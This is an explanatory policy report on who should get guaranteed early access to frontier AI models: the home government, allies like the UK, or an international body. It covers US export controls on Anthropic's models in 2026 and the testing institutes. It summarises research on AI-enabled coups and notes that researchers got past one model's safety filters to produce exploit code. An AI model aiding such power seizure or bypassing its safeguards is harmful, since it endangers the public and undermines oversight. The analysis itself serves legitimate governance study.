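# Who should be guaranteed access to frontier AI: the home government, its allies or an international body

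## What guaranteed access is and who could receive it

Guaranteed access to frontier AI is a proposed arrangement that entitles a government or other public body to use frontier models early, without waiting for the companies that build them to offer access. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and only a handful of companies make them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The guarantee comes from a law, treaty or contract that the recipient can enforce. The term doesn't cover access that a company grants as a courtesy, or that a government tolerates but can withdraw at will.

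By that definition, even the US government has little guaranteed access. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may choose to give federal agencies their strongest models up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and the order states that it does not create mandatory licensing. A month earlier, Ball and Frazier (2026) had argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration lacked the authority to make such vetting compulsory.

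### The insider advantage

A company can use a new model as soon as training ends. Everyone else waits while engineers teach it to refuse harmful requests and reduce the cost of running it. OpenAI, for example, announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it about four months later. In early 2026, companies' internal models were about two months ahead of the public ones, according to *Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. This lead gives people inside these companies an insider advantage, meaning abilities that outsiders cannot match and may not know about.

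*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, makes the best-known argument that two months may not remain a modest advantage. They consider AI that outperforms the top human experts in fields useful for seizing power, such as weapons development, hacking and political strategy. They argue that the danger lies in exclusive access, because a would-be usurper would gain little if opponents had the same help. In an August 2025 interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said the advantage comes from both gaining control of powerful AI and denying opponents anything comparable.

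Davidson and his co-authors expect access to narrow both between companies and within them. Rising training costs will push some developers out of the race. The first company to automate AI research may then pull far ahead of the rest, and a delay of a few months could then mean an enormous difference in capability. A government might also merge the remaining projects for security. Inside a company, managers will restrict the most dangerous abilities, but a chief executive can demand an exemption by citing productivity, and a head of state can do so by citing national security. Companies also have to give their best models to many researchers today because they need their work, but they will no longer have to once AI does the research.

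This argument concerns systems much more capable than those of April 2025, and its proponents concede that they do not know how much of an advantage AI would give anyone in politics or strategy. When AXRP pressed Davidson for the probability that the United States suffers an AI-enabled coup, he said 10% and called the number "very made up". But the case for early government access does not depend on the risk of a coup. The America First Policy Institute supports early access because of a more ordinary worry, that a foreign power could steal an unreleased model and attack American networks with better AI than their defenders have.

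The coup argument also weakens the case for the simplest remedy, handing the model to a government. A head of state is one of the people who might abuse exclusive access, so this remedy reduces the danger but also moves part of it to the government.

### What the Forethought report recommends

Davidson and colleagues want several independent parties to share access, rather than one government receiving everything. They list different parties for different abilities.

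They oppose wide sharing of AI abilities for military research and want several government bodies to oversee that work. They think hacking ability should go first to the people who secure critical systems, especially inside AI companies and the military, and then more widely. They want employees, auditors and AI safety institutes to have the abilities that speed up AI research, so that nobody can build undetectable loyalties into a model. They think strategic ability, which includes planning, forecasting and persuasion, should be public wherever possible.

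Where strategic ability is too risky to publish, the report recommends sharing it with employees, board members, auditors and representatives of all political parties "and from foreign governments". An appendix on the same kind of ability lists possible "trusted actors", including officials of international organisations and trusted foreign governments, and recommends giving them the same level of access as the head of state and the company's executives. If a developer withholds an ability from these people, they should at least be able to monitor how others use it. Elsewhere the report gives allies a smaller role. They should receive information "where possible" and would "ideally" help to oversee any single national AI project.

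The report supports giving foreign recipients full-strength access for advice and planning. It gives no direct support for giving them the hacking and military abilities that their defence ministries would presumably want most. Withholding those abilities is also difficult in practice. A general-purpose model comes with all its abilities together, so separating them requires a filtered version, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a form of its Mythos 5 model with reduced abilities in hacking, biology and AI research. Users found ways around some of those filters within days of its release.

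### The terms of an access promise

Access to a model can vary in purpose, form, timing and amount, in the uses it permits, and in who can take it away. Two governments can therefore both have access and be in very different positions.

The most important feature of guaranteed access is its purpose. Testing access lets a government examine a model's abilities and risks. Operational access lets it use the model for its own work, such as cyber defence or intelligence analysis. Most existing agreements are for testing. Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, to review their models before release, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

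Access for testing only gives a government little power, because it cannot use the model for anything else. In spring 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used a restricted Anthropic model to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, according to R&D World. If a government institute had held the same model in the same weeks for testing only, it could have learned that the model finds browser flaws very quickly and warned ministers, but the vulnerabilities would have remained. A warning is still useful, because it lets the government prepare or put pressure on the company.

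The form of access determines who holds the model. With hosted access, the developer or the home government keeps the model on its own servers, and the recipient sends requests over a connection. The alternative is to give the recipient a copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which it can run without anyone's permission if it has enough computing power. That usually requires a data centre, as the law firm Bristows points out, so a copy is of little use to a government without one. A copy is also very hard to take back. Just Security notes that no one can withdraw weights once a company has published them openly. A copy held by one ministry is less exposed, but its safety would still depend on how well the ministry guards it, and its return on the ministry's good faith.

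Hosted access varies in depth. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts the access of outside evaluators into levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends questions and sees only the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, and perhaps permission to retrain the model on new data. White-box access covers everything, including the weights and the training data. The scheme is meant for independent evaluators and excludes government regulators, but it fits them well enough. In principle, an inspector could examine the weights on the developer's premises and leave without a copy, so even deep access does not require possession of the model.

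The access window is the period in which one recipient has a model and the next does not. Its length depends on which event the promise of access is timed from. If a company promises access a set time before the planned release date, its staff may have been using the model for weeks before the government sees it, and the promise may not cover a model the company never means to release. The America First Policy Institute would time access from the point when a model equals or beats the company's best existing model.

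The amount of access each party gets is easy to overlook. Davidson and colleagues warn that exclusive power can survive shared access if one party keeps most of the computing power needed to run the model. They calculate that by 2030 the largest AI company may have about 10²³ operations per second, while estimates for a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI becomes as efficient as the brain, the company could run between a million and 10 billion human-equivalent workers. Even at the low end of this wide range, a ministry with a few thousand accounts would be far from parity.

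Access also depends on what the recipient may do with the model. In July 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier company to put its models on classified US networks, on terms that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked for any lawful military use instead, and Anthropic refused, as the Hudson Institute recounts. A supplier's terms can therefore rule out uses that even a home government with operational access wants.

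Finally, access depends on who has the power to withdraw it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", according to the wording published by The Stack. Anthropic could not separate American users from others, so it shut off both models worldwide. A customer abroad could have had a valid contract with Anthropic on 11 June and still lost access by 13 June. The department began easing the controls two weeks after the order. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

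### Which government is the home government

The June 2026 cut-off also suggests defining a home government as the one with legal power over a developer and its servers, which can order a model switched off or restrict who uses it. In practice, that means the United States or China. The founders' nationality and the laboratory's address do not determine which government qualifies.

Google DeepMind's home government is hard to identify. Its founders built the company in London, and Google bought it in 2014 for £400 million. According to ThePrint's *London's DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (2026), that price gave the American owner "the right to run it as it pleases". But for years the London unit operated semi-independently and even took over Google's other AI work, so a Briton might reasonably have thought of it as a British laboratory with an American shareholder.

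That became harder to believe in August 2026, when co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs Google's AI research and operations from Mountain View, California, while Hassabis stays in London as chairman (The Straits Times, 2026, *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*). The move changed where decisions are made but not the legal position, which had been the same since 2014.

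Britain does have some power over Google DeepMind. British law applies to the London office and the people in it, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes joint work on testing frontier models, though this is co-operation between partners. The company's home government is the United States, and Britain is an ally with unusually good knowledge of the company's work. If Washington issued an order like the June one for Google's Gemini models, its terms would cover British researchers in London who had helped to build them. Having servers in Britain would not necessarily help. The UK hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, according to an analysis reported by the University of Oxford.

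### The three designs and the standards for judging them

Proposals for guaranteed access differ mainly in how closely the recipient is tied to the home government. The Five Eyes in the table are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which form an intelligence partnership.

| Design | Who would use the model | What would secure the promise | Who could still cut it off | Nearest thing in late 2026 |
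|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home government alone | Agencies of the state with legal power over the developer | Domestic law or a procurement contract | The developer, if the terms are voluntary | The voluntary US preview and CAISI's testing agreements |
| Allied governments | The United Kingdom alone, or all the Five Eyes members | A treaty with the home government, a contract with the developer, or both | The home government, and the developer if no law binds it | Testing by the UK AI Security Institute |
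| International body | Staff who answer to many member states | A treaty that the home government applies to its developers | The home government, while the model stays on servers under its control | A suggestion: Davidson and colleagues count officials of international organisations among possible trusted actors |

Security is one standard for judging these designs. Each new recipient is another place from which someone could steal or misuse the model, and that risk has to be weighed against what the recipient can protect by using it.

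Legitimacy concerns who authorised the recipient to hold this power and who can stop the recipient from abusing it. Secrecy makes both harder to establish. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that who may use these models is shifting from a question of open politics to a narrower one of national security.

The remaining standard is the effect on national advantage, meaning whether an arrangement narrows the lead of the developers' home country or makes it permanent. People abroad have a stake in this even if they trust the present American or Chinese government. Davidson and colleagues argue that whoever seized power in the leading AI country might go on to dominate the rest of the world, where most people have no vote in that country. Adding recipients does not necessarily reduce that risk. If Washington gave all its Five Eyes partners hosted access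 on generous terms, many more officials could use the model, but Washington could still cut them off.

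## First access for the home government

Home-only access has two parts, priority and exclusion. Priority means that the government gets each model before other users do. Exclusion means that it can stop others from using the model. Without exclusion, priority ends when the developer launches the model. The United States tried both within ten days in June 2026. First, an executive order invited developers to show the government their models early but disclaimed any power to require it. Then the Commerce Department sent a letter barring foreign nationals anywhere from using two Anthropic models, and Anthropic had to comply.

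### Priority under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, which is mainly about cyber defence, on 2 June 2026. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, traces the order to Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model with alarming hacking abilities. The text published by the White House gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up the preview. They included the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks.

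The agencies first design a classified benchmark of how well models can hack and choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has reached that level, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA, among others. A developer can ask for this decision while still building the model. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the federal government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the security of critical infrastructure in mind.

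Only hacking ability counts towards the designation. A model that was excellent at political strategy but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order, although Davidson and colleagues also worry about a few people controlling strategic ability. This may matter little in practice, because general-purpose models usually improve at many things at once. The choice of test also determines who runs it. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian standards body, makes the final decision, and that developers may not know in advance whether their models will qualify.

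An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, another law firm's guide. The cut to 30 matters a good deal for the insider advantage because it lets a developer's staff keep a head start. A 90-day preview would have exceeded the roughly two-month lead that internal models had in early 2026, so a developer would have had to share a model before its own staff had used it much, or postpone the release.

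The government's head start over the public depends on how long the partner phase lasts, since the 30 days end when partners get the model and the public usually waits longer. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to selected partners on 26 June, and the administration cleared it for broad release on 8 July. If the government had used a full 30-day window before the partner launch, it would have had GPT-5.6 about six weeks before that clearance. If company staff had a two-month lead over the public, they would have had the model to themselves for two or three weeks before the government got it.

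The order is vague about what the government may do with a model during the window. It grants "access", subject to appropriate requirements on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use. It leaves those requirements to the voluntary framework that the agencies were to write. The section doesn't limit the government to testing. A separate section directs CISA to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, so the order provides for operational access for cyber defence. It doesn't contain the terms that would determine whether the NSA could also use a preview to find flaws in foreign networks.

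The order also gives the government no way to compel access, and Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit scheme without a statute. Developers get little protection either. A standard closing clause says the order creates no rights enforceable against the United States, so a company whose model leaked from an agency could not sue based on the order and would need a contract instead.

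### Testing under the CAISI agreements

Before the order, the government saw new models early mostly through agreements between five developers and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. Anthropic had by then worked with US government testers for nearly two years, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

These agreements ensure that somebody outside the company knows what a new model can do. This helps somewhat against the insider advantage, because officials cannot prepare for an ability they have never heard of. It helped more when CAISI could also tell the public. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*'s unnamed sources, reports that administration officials have since directed CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies implement the order. If that is right, only the company and the executive branch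 now know what the model can do.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official told Semafor that the agencies had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Officials went over it with invited companies on 4 August but did not publish it or let the companies keep a copy. Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, and a month later they were working largely from memory, according to an Axios *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September.

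Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended the meetings. According to an Axios *Scoop* (2026) published on the day of the meetings, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. One source later told Axios that the definition amounts to the government telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model. Open models are exempt. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, rather than a single office.

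Some of the reported terms affect the insider advantage. During the 30-day review, the model must be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have only limited access. Axios doesn't specify whose employees. If the limit applies to the developer's staff, it is the only known provision that restricts insiders' use of a new model while the government examines it. If it applies only to officials, it is a precaution against leaks. At the same meetings, officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible. This saves the government from testing a version that will soon change, but it also means that company staff will have been using the model, or something near it, for some time.

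In mid-October the framework was still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that nobody outside the process could tell whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The home government has a preview that it cannot enforce, on terms that most of Congress and most of the industry cannot read. Yet companies have largely gone along with it, and the events of June help to explain why.

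### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. It put Fable 5, the filtered version, on general sale but limited Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for selected organisations that do defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

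The two sides disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, as saying that the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the flaws were minor. It later reported that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. This was a company's test of its own product, but the claim is specific and anyone with the Amazon report could check it.

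The Commerce Department's letter, which arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to a foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

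The order applied only to foreigners, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too. Any federal agency that had started using Mythos 5 that week would also have lost it.

Early access to Fable 5 did not keep the US government from making a hasty decision about it. Before launch, Anthropic had worked on the model's safeguards with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers for thousands of hours in total. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which sent the letter, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and later safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had preceded the letter and that none was required, according to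 S&P Global (2026).

### How access came back

The department first restored access on 26 June, when Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Albergotti and Smith's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

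Anthropic had shut down access worldwide because it could not sort millions of users by passport, but it could easily switch on accounts for a list of 100 known organisations. The drawback of a list is that it reverses the default. Under the 12 June letter only foreign users lost access, at least on paper, whereas under the 26 June letter nobody could use Mythos 5 unless an official had approved their organisation.

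Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Although the legal restriction had gone, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to the approved American organisations and said it was still co-ordinating with the government about access for other Glasswing members, including the international ones.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also rejected harmless coding requests more often. It promised government partners expanded early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, so that they could test the models and the safeguards. It also promised staff to work beside the government's evaluators and a large allocation of computing power for testing and research. According to the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted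 the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments.

Some of this continued work Anthropic was already doing, as the company says. Still, the sequence suggests how the two parts of home-only access support each other. The government had no legal power to demand early access, but it had, or claimed to have, the power to close a company's foreign market in an afternoon. A company that has just been through that has good reason to offer early access without being asked.

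### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The government's legal power to exclude others is less certain than Anthropic's quick compliance might suggest. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department cited two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

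Neither provision settles whether a foreigner who uses a hosted model has received an export. Someone in Toronto who sends Fable 5 a question gets text back, and the weights never leave the server. The Commerce Department told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The law firm Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought the department lacked this power.

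Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the government's legal theory plausible on its face, but his analysis shows that it gets weaker as the control covers more. Export law fits the weights best, since they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would cover only the foreign employees who handle them, possibly including the people needed to fix the safeguards. The government could instead argue that certain outputs, such as working attack code, are controlled information. It would then have to explain why it had banned all foreign use, including harmless questions, and the only good explanation is that the filters don't work, which was the point in dispute.

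The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful that access counts as an export. Handing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if there is a "release" of the technology, and under the department's own rules potential access is not enough. The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic itself accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner that version as this kind of export.

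The analogy is good but not decisive, because distilling a frontier model may be a more practical form of theft than reconstructing old software. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the department withdrew the controls a week later, before any court had to decide the matter.

The home government's legal claim is strongest over copies of the weights, which it could hardly recover once they were abroad, and weakest over hosted use, which it can easily cut off. Congress could remove the doubt about hosted use by passing the remote access bill. Until it does, a foreign customer who is cut off might win in court, but would probably spend weeks without the model first.

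### Government approval of partner lists

The June letters controlled one company's models for less than three weeks. A government say over who joins the companies' own early access programmes would be a more lasting form of exclusion. Anthropic had chosen the members of its programme, Project Glasswing, itself, and OpenAI ran a similar programme, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model. CNBC reported in July that both programmes' member lists would now need explicit government approval, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter, one of whom said the White House would give its approval through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

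A White House official denied it, telling CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

The public evidence lies between these accounts. The list attached to the 26 June letter was certainly an approval, because a foreign organisation left off it could not lawfully receive Mythos 5 without a licence, and in practice no organisation left off it received the model. OpenAI's case is less clear-cut. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that two White House offices asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners, the first such request before a launch. OpenAI agreed, and said only that it had shared its partners' names with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement.

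The denial could therefore be accurate in a narrow sense, since no known rule requires a company to submit its list. But a company that expects trouble if it launches without Washington's approval will wait for that approval. The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only" and reads the cut-off as an implicit threat to every developer. According to the source who spoke to Axios, though, OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic lost its models, so fear of the same treatment can't be the whole reason for its co-operation.

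If the government controlled the lists, home-only access would let it use a model first and also decide who got access next, including which foreign governments. When the framework was finished in August, nobody outside the process could tell whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner.

### China's draft export controls

China, the other home government with frontier developers under its law, is building its power to exclude in nearly the opposite way. Reports in July suggested that Beijing might offer its most advanced models to foreigners only under restrictive conditions (Jamison, *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, 2026). On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

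The draft would control the deployment of restricted models on servers overseas, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces, the kind of access that the American letter stopped. Technology already public through open release or research papers would be exempt. A foreign ministry could therefore keep using a model hosted in China, but would come under the controls if it wanted a restricted model in its own data centre.

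China's approach is closer to traditional export law than the American one, and easier for a company to plan around. China published a draft covering a whole class of technology, whereas the US Commerce Department sent one company a confidential letter that took effect the same evening. Until a final Chinese list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

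Beijing gives up little control by not restricting foreign use of hosted models. A model on a Chinese server remains subject to Chinese law, and a later order could cut off foreign users regardless of the export rules. Export controls keep technology in the country but don't guarantee any government agency first access.

### The case for home-only access

The American record so far reflects poorly on the design, but improvised rules caused much of what went wrong. Congress could do better by passing a statute that defines the covered models, requires developers to share them on a fixed date, states what agencies may do with them and lets a judge review any order to withdraw a model.

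Such a law would not need a treaty or the approval of a foreign parliament. One legal system already governs the company, its American servers and the officials who would use the model, and one legislature can change the rules when the technology changes. There is also some agreement on the principle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote days before the cut-off that the government should have the power to block a model that independent assessment finds too dangerous, with protection against favouritism. The Center for American Progress distrusts the administration but also wants the executive to be able to restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review.

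A single recipient is also easier to hold responsible. Within six days of the June letter, Rep. Liccardo's office asked the department to account for its use of export law, in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). The customer's lawsuit followed within eleven days, and Kessler faced questions in the House in July. None of this stopped the order, but everyone knew which department had issued it and where to complain. If six governments had made the decision jointly, each could have blamed the others.

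Limiting access to the home government also makes the model easier to keep secret. A model with the hacking ability of Mythos 5 is valuable to steal, and every additional government brings more staff, more networks and another system of security clearances. But the home government has already weakened this advantage by sharing its access. The June exemption covered more than 100 institutions and their foreign employees. One allied ministry with hosted access would be a modest addition to that group, unless its staff needed unusually deep access or a copy of the weights.

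The strongest practical argument for giving the home government first access is speed. If a model turned out to be dangerous, hours might matter, and Anthropic shut down both of its models within hours of the letter. No alliance or international organisation is likely to act that fast unless it has delegated the decision in advance. But the government acted this fast by skipping steps that might have caught a mistake. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an article opposing the shutdown, calls export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. The haste also hurt defenders, as CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, points out. People who had been using the models to protect networks lost them along with everyone else, and some allies began to wonder how far to rely on American suppliers.

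Home-only access can also help foreigners a little. If an American agency uses an early model to find a flaw in widely used software, and the vendor fixes it, users everywhere get the fix. The order's clearinghouse exists partly to distribute such patches. But this works only for flaws the agency chooses to report. The NSA, which decides which models the order covers, also collects foreign intelligence, and unreported flaws can be very useful for that work.

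### When the government is the danger

Government access is supposed to check the people inside AI companies, and it does if those people act alone. Suppose a chief executive secretly used an unreleased model to hack rivals or manipulate an election. An NSA team with 30 days' access to the same model would know what it could do, and would have a chance of using it to find the attack and defend against it. Without access, the team might not understand what it was seeing.

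The check fails if the government is the one abusing the model. The order gives access to "the Federal Government", but the officials it names all work for the president. Congress, the courts and the opposition party get no access during the window. For up to 30 days, a president's appointees could have a model that none of the president's domestic opponents can use, which is the kind of exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues. A month's lead is small today, but it would matter much more if AI research itself sped up.

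The power over partner lists makes this worse. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and excluding the Democratic National Committee. It also imagines the administration holding back one company's model while clearing that of a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Nobody has shown that anything like these hypothetical cases has happened, but they are hard to rule out while the framework and the lists stay secret.

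The cut-off may have been motivated by a grudge against Anthropic, by the model's strength, or by both. The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic since February over the company's limits on military use, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models from other companies. But within two weeks the White House had asked OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel, to restrict GPT-5.6, and the source who spoke to Axios said this was simply what now happened to models of that strength. Outsiders have no good way to tell what the motive was, and under a home-only design no other party has both access to the model and the standing to ask.

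Collusion is even harder to detect. If a company's leaders and the head of state wanted to misuse a model together, government access would not hinder them, because the only two parties with the model would both be involved.

A company can also be a check on the government, as Anthropic was when it refused the Pentagon's terms in early 2026. Exclusion weakens that check. Before June, a developer that refused the government risked losing a large customer. Now it could lose every customer abroad because of one letter and, if it still can't tell which customers are foreign, every customer at home too.

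## The United Kingdom as a single allied recipient

The United Kingdom is the best available test of whether a close ally could count on access to American models. In August 2026 its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Sandle of Reuters that British testers saw almost every Western frontier model before release, and that no other country except the United States did. But the US government had refused Britain an exemption from the June cut-off, and in September it asked developers to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished with the models.

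### Testing access since 2023

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The companies made this promise, not the US government, and no statute obliged them to keep it. The wording was also vague, since "early" could mean three months or three days before release, and "priority" might mean only getting access before most others. Because the access was for research and safety, Britain could study the models, but a ministry could not have used one to defend hospital networks.

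That November the government set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of its science and technology department. Companies have since made voluntary agreements with it, and CEPA lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among those that have shared frontier models for evaluation before deployment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and that only legislation would change this. The latest Google DeepMind agreement is a memorandum of understanding, which British officials normally use when they don't intend to create legal duties.

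Testing has been useful despite its weak legal basis. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, when developers can still fix them. The institute also briefs ministers and allied governments on what new models can do.

AISI does some of this work with CAISI, its American counterpart. In September 2025 the two institutes' evaluations led OpenAI and Anthropic to make specific security improvements, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). In July 2026 the institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, a week after its developer announced it. This collaboration is the only part of the British arrangement in which the US government is a partner. The agreement covers joint work on models, but developers still decide which unreleased models the testers get.

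Britain has had much less operational access. In February 2025 the government said it would explore using Anthropic's AI to improve public services, and Fortune (2025) reported that it wanted similar partnerships with other companies. The plan was to find uses for a commercial assistant, and it included no promise of models before other customers had them. By October 2026 ministers had a more ambitious plan to use frontier AI to protect government departments from cyberattack, as Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. An interruption to such a system could leave a department less well defended, which is more serious than the delay to a report caused by an interruption to testing.

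### The refused exemption of June 2026

The American order of 12 June covered all foreign nationals and made no exception for allies. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had his officials spend the following weekend lobbying the White House, according to *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026). They wanted an exemption for British nationals and companies, which would have covered far more than AISI's testing.

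The evidence that Washington refused is strong, although it comes from unnamed people. A source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain. A Trump administration official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical", in a story reposted on the blog Awesome Capital as *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). On 16 June, Koopman's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (2026) described the White House as "poised to reject" the request, and DW later reported the rejection as a fact. Later events support these accounts. Britain never got its own exemption, and Fable 5 came back for everyone at once on 1 July, which fits Koopman's earlier report that officials thought a general rollback more likely than a favour to one ally.

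The official who called an exemption illogical had a point, given what Britain asked for. Giving access to everyone with a British passport would have required the nationality checks that Anthropic could not carry out.

This objection would not have applied to a short list of British institutions. When the Commerce Department restored Mythos 5 to a list of organisations on 26 June, it could just as easily have included AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps defend Britain's networks. The listed organisations were American, although G7 leaders had discussed a scheme for "trusted partners" at their summit about ten days earlier, as Rose, Rinke and Payne reported for Reuters. If Britain seeks a guarantee, it would do better to name a few institutions and the work they need the model for than to ask for an exemption for the whole country.

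The United Kingdom's long friendship and intelligence sharing with the United States did not protect British users from losing access. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), both at the University of Surrey, note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that government users in allied countries lost the models without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. They conclude that a producing state can withdraw access within days and "without regard to alliances". After the controls ended, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on 2 July that the administration was still keeping allies from the most powerful models, and that the Commerce Department retained the power to withdraw access.

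### The September request to test in America first

The next interruption looked at first like one company's decision. On 9 September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, Mythos 5.1, to AISI. The Cabinet Office did not criticise Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI was still working closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

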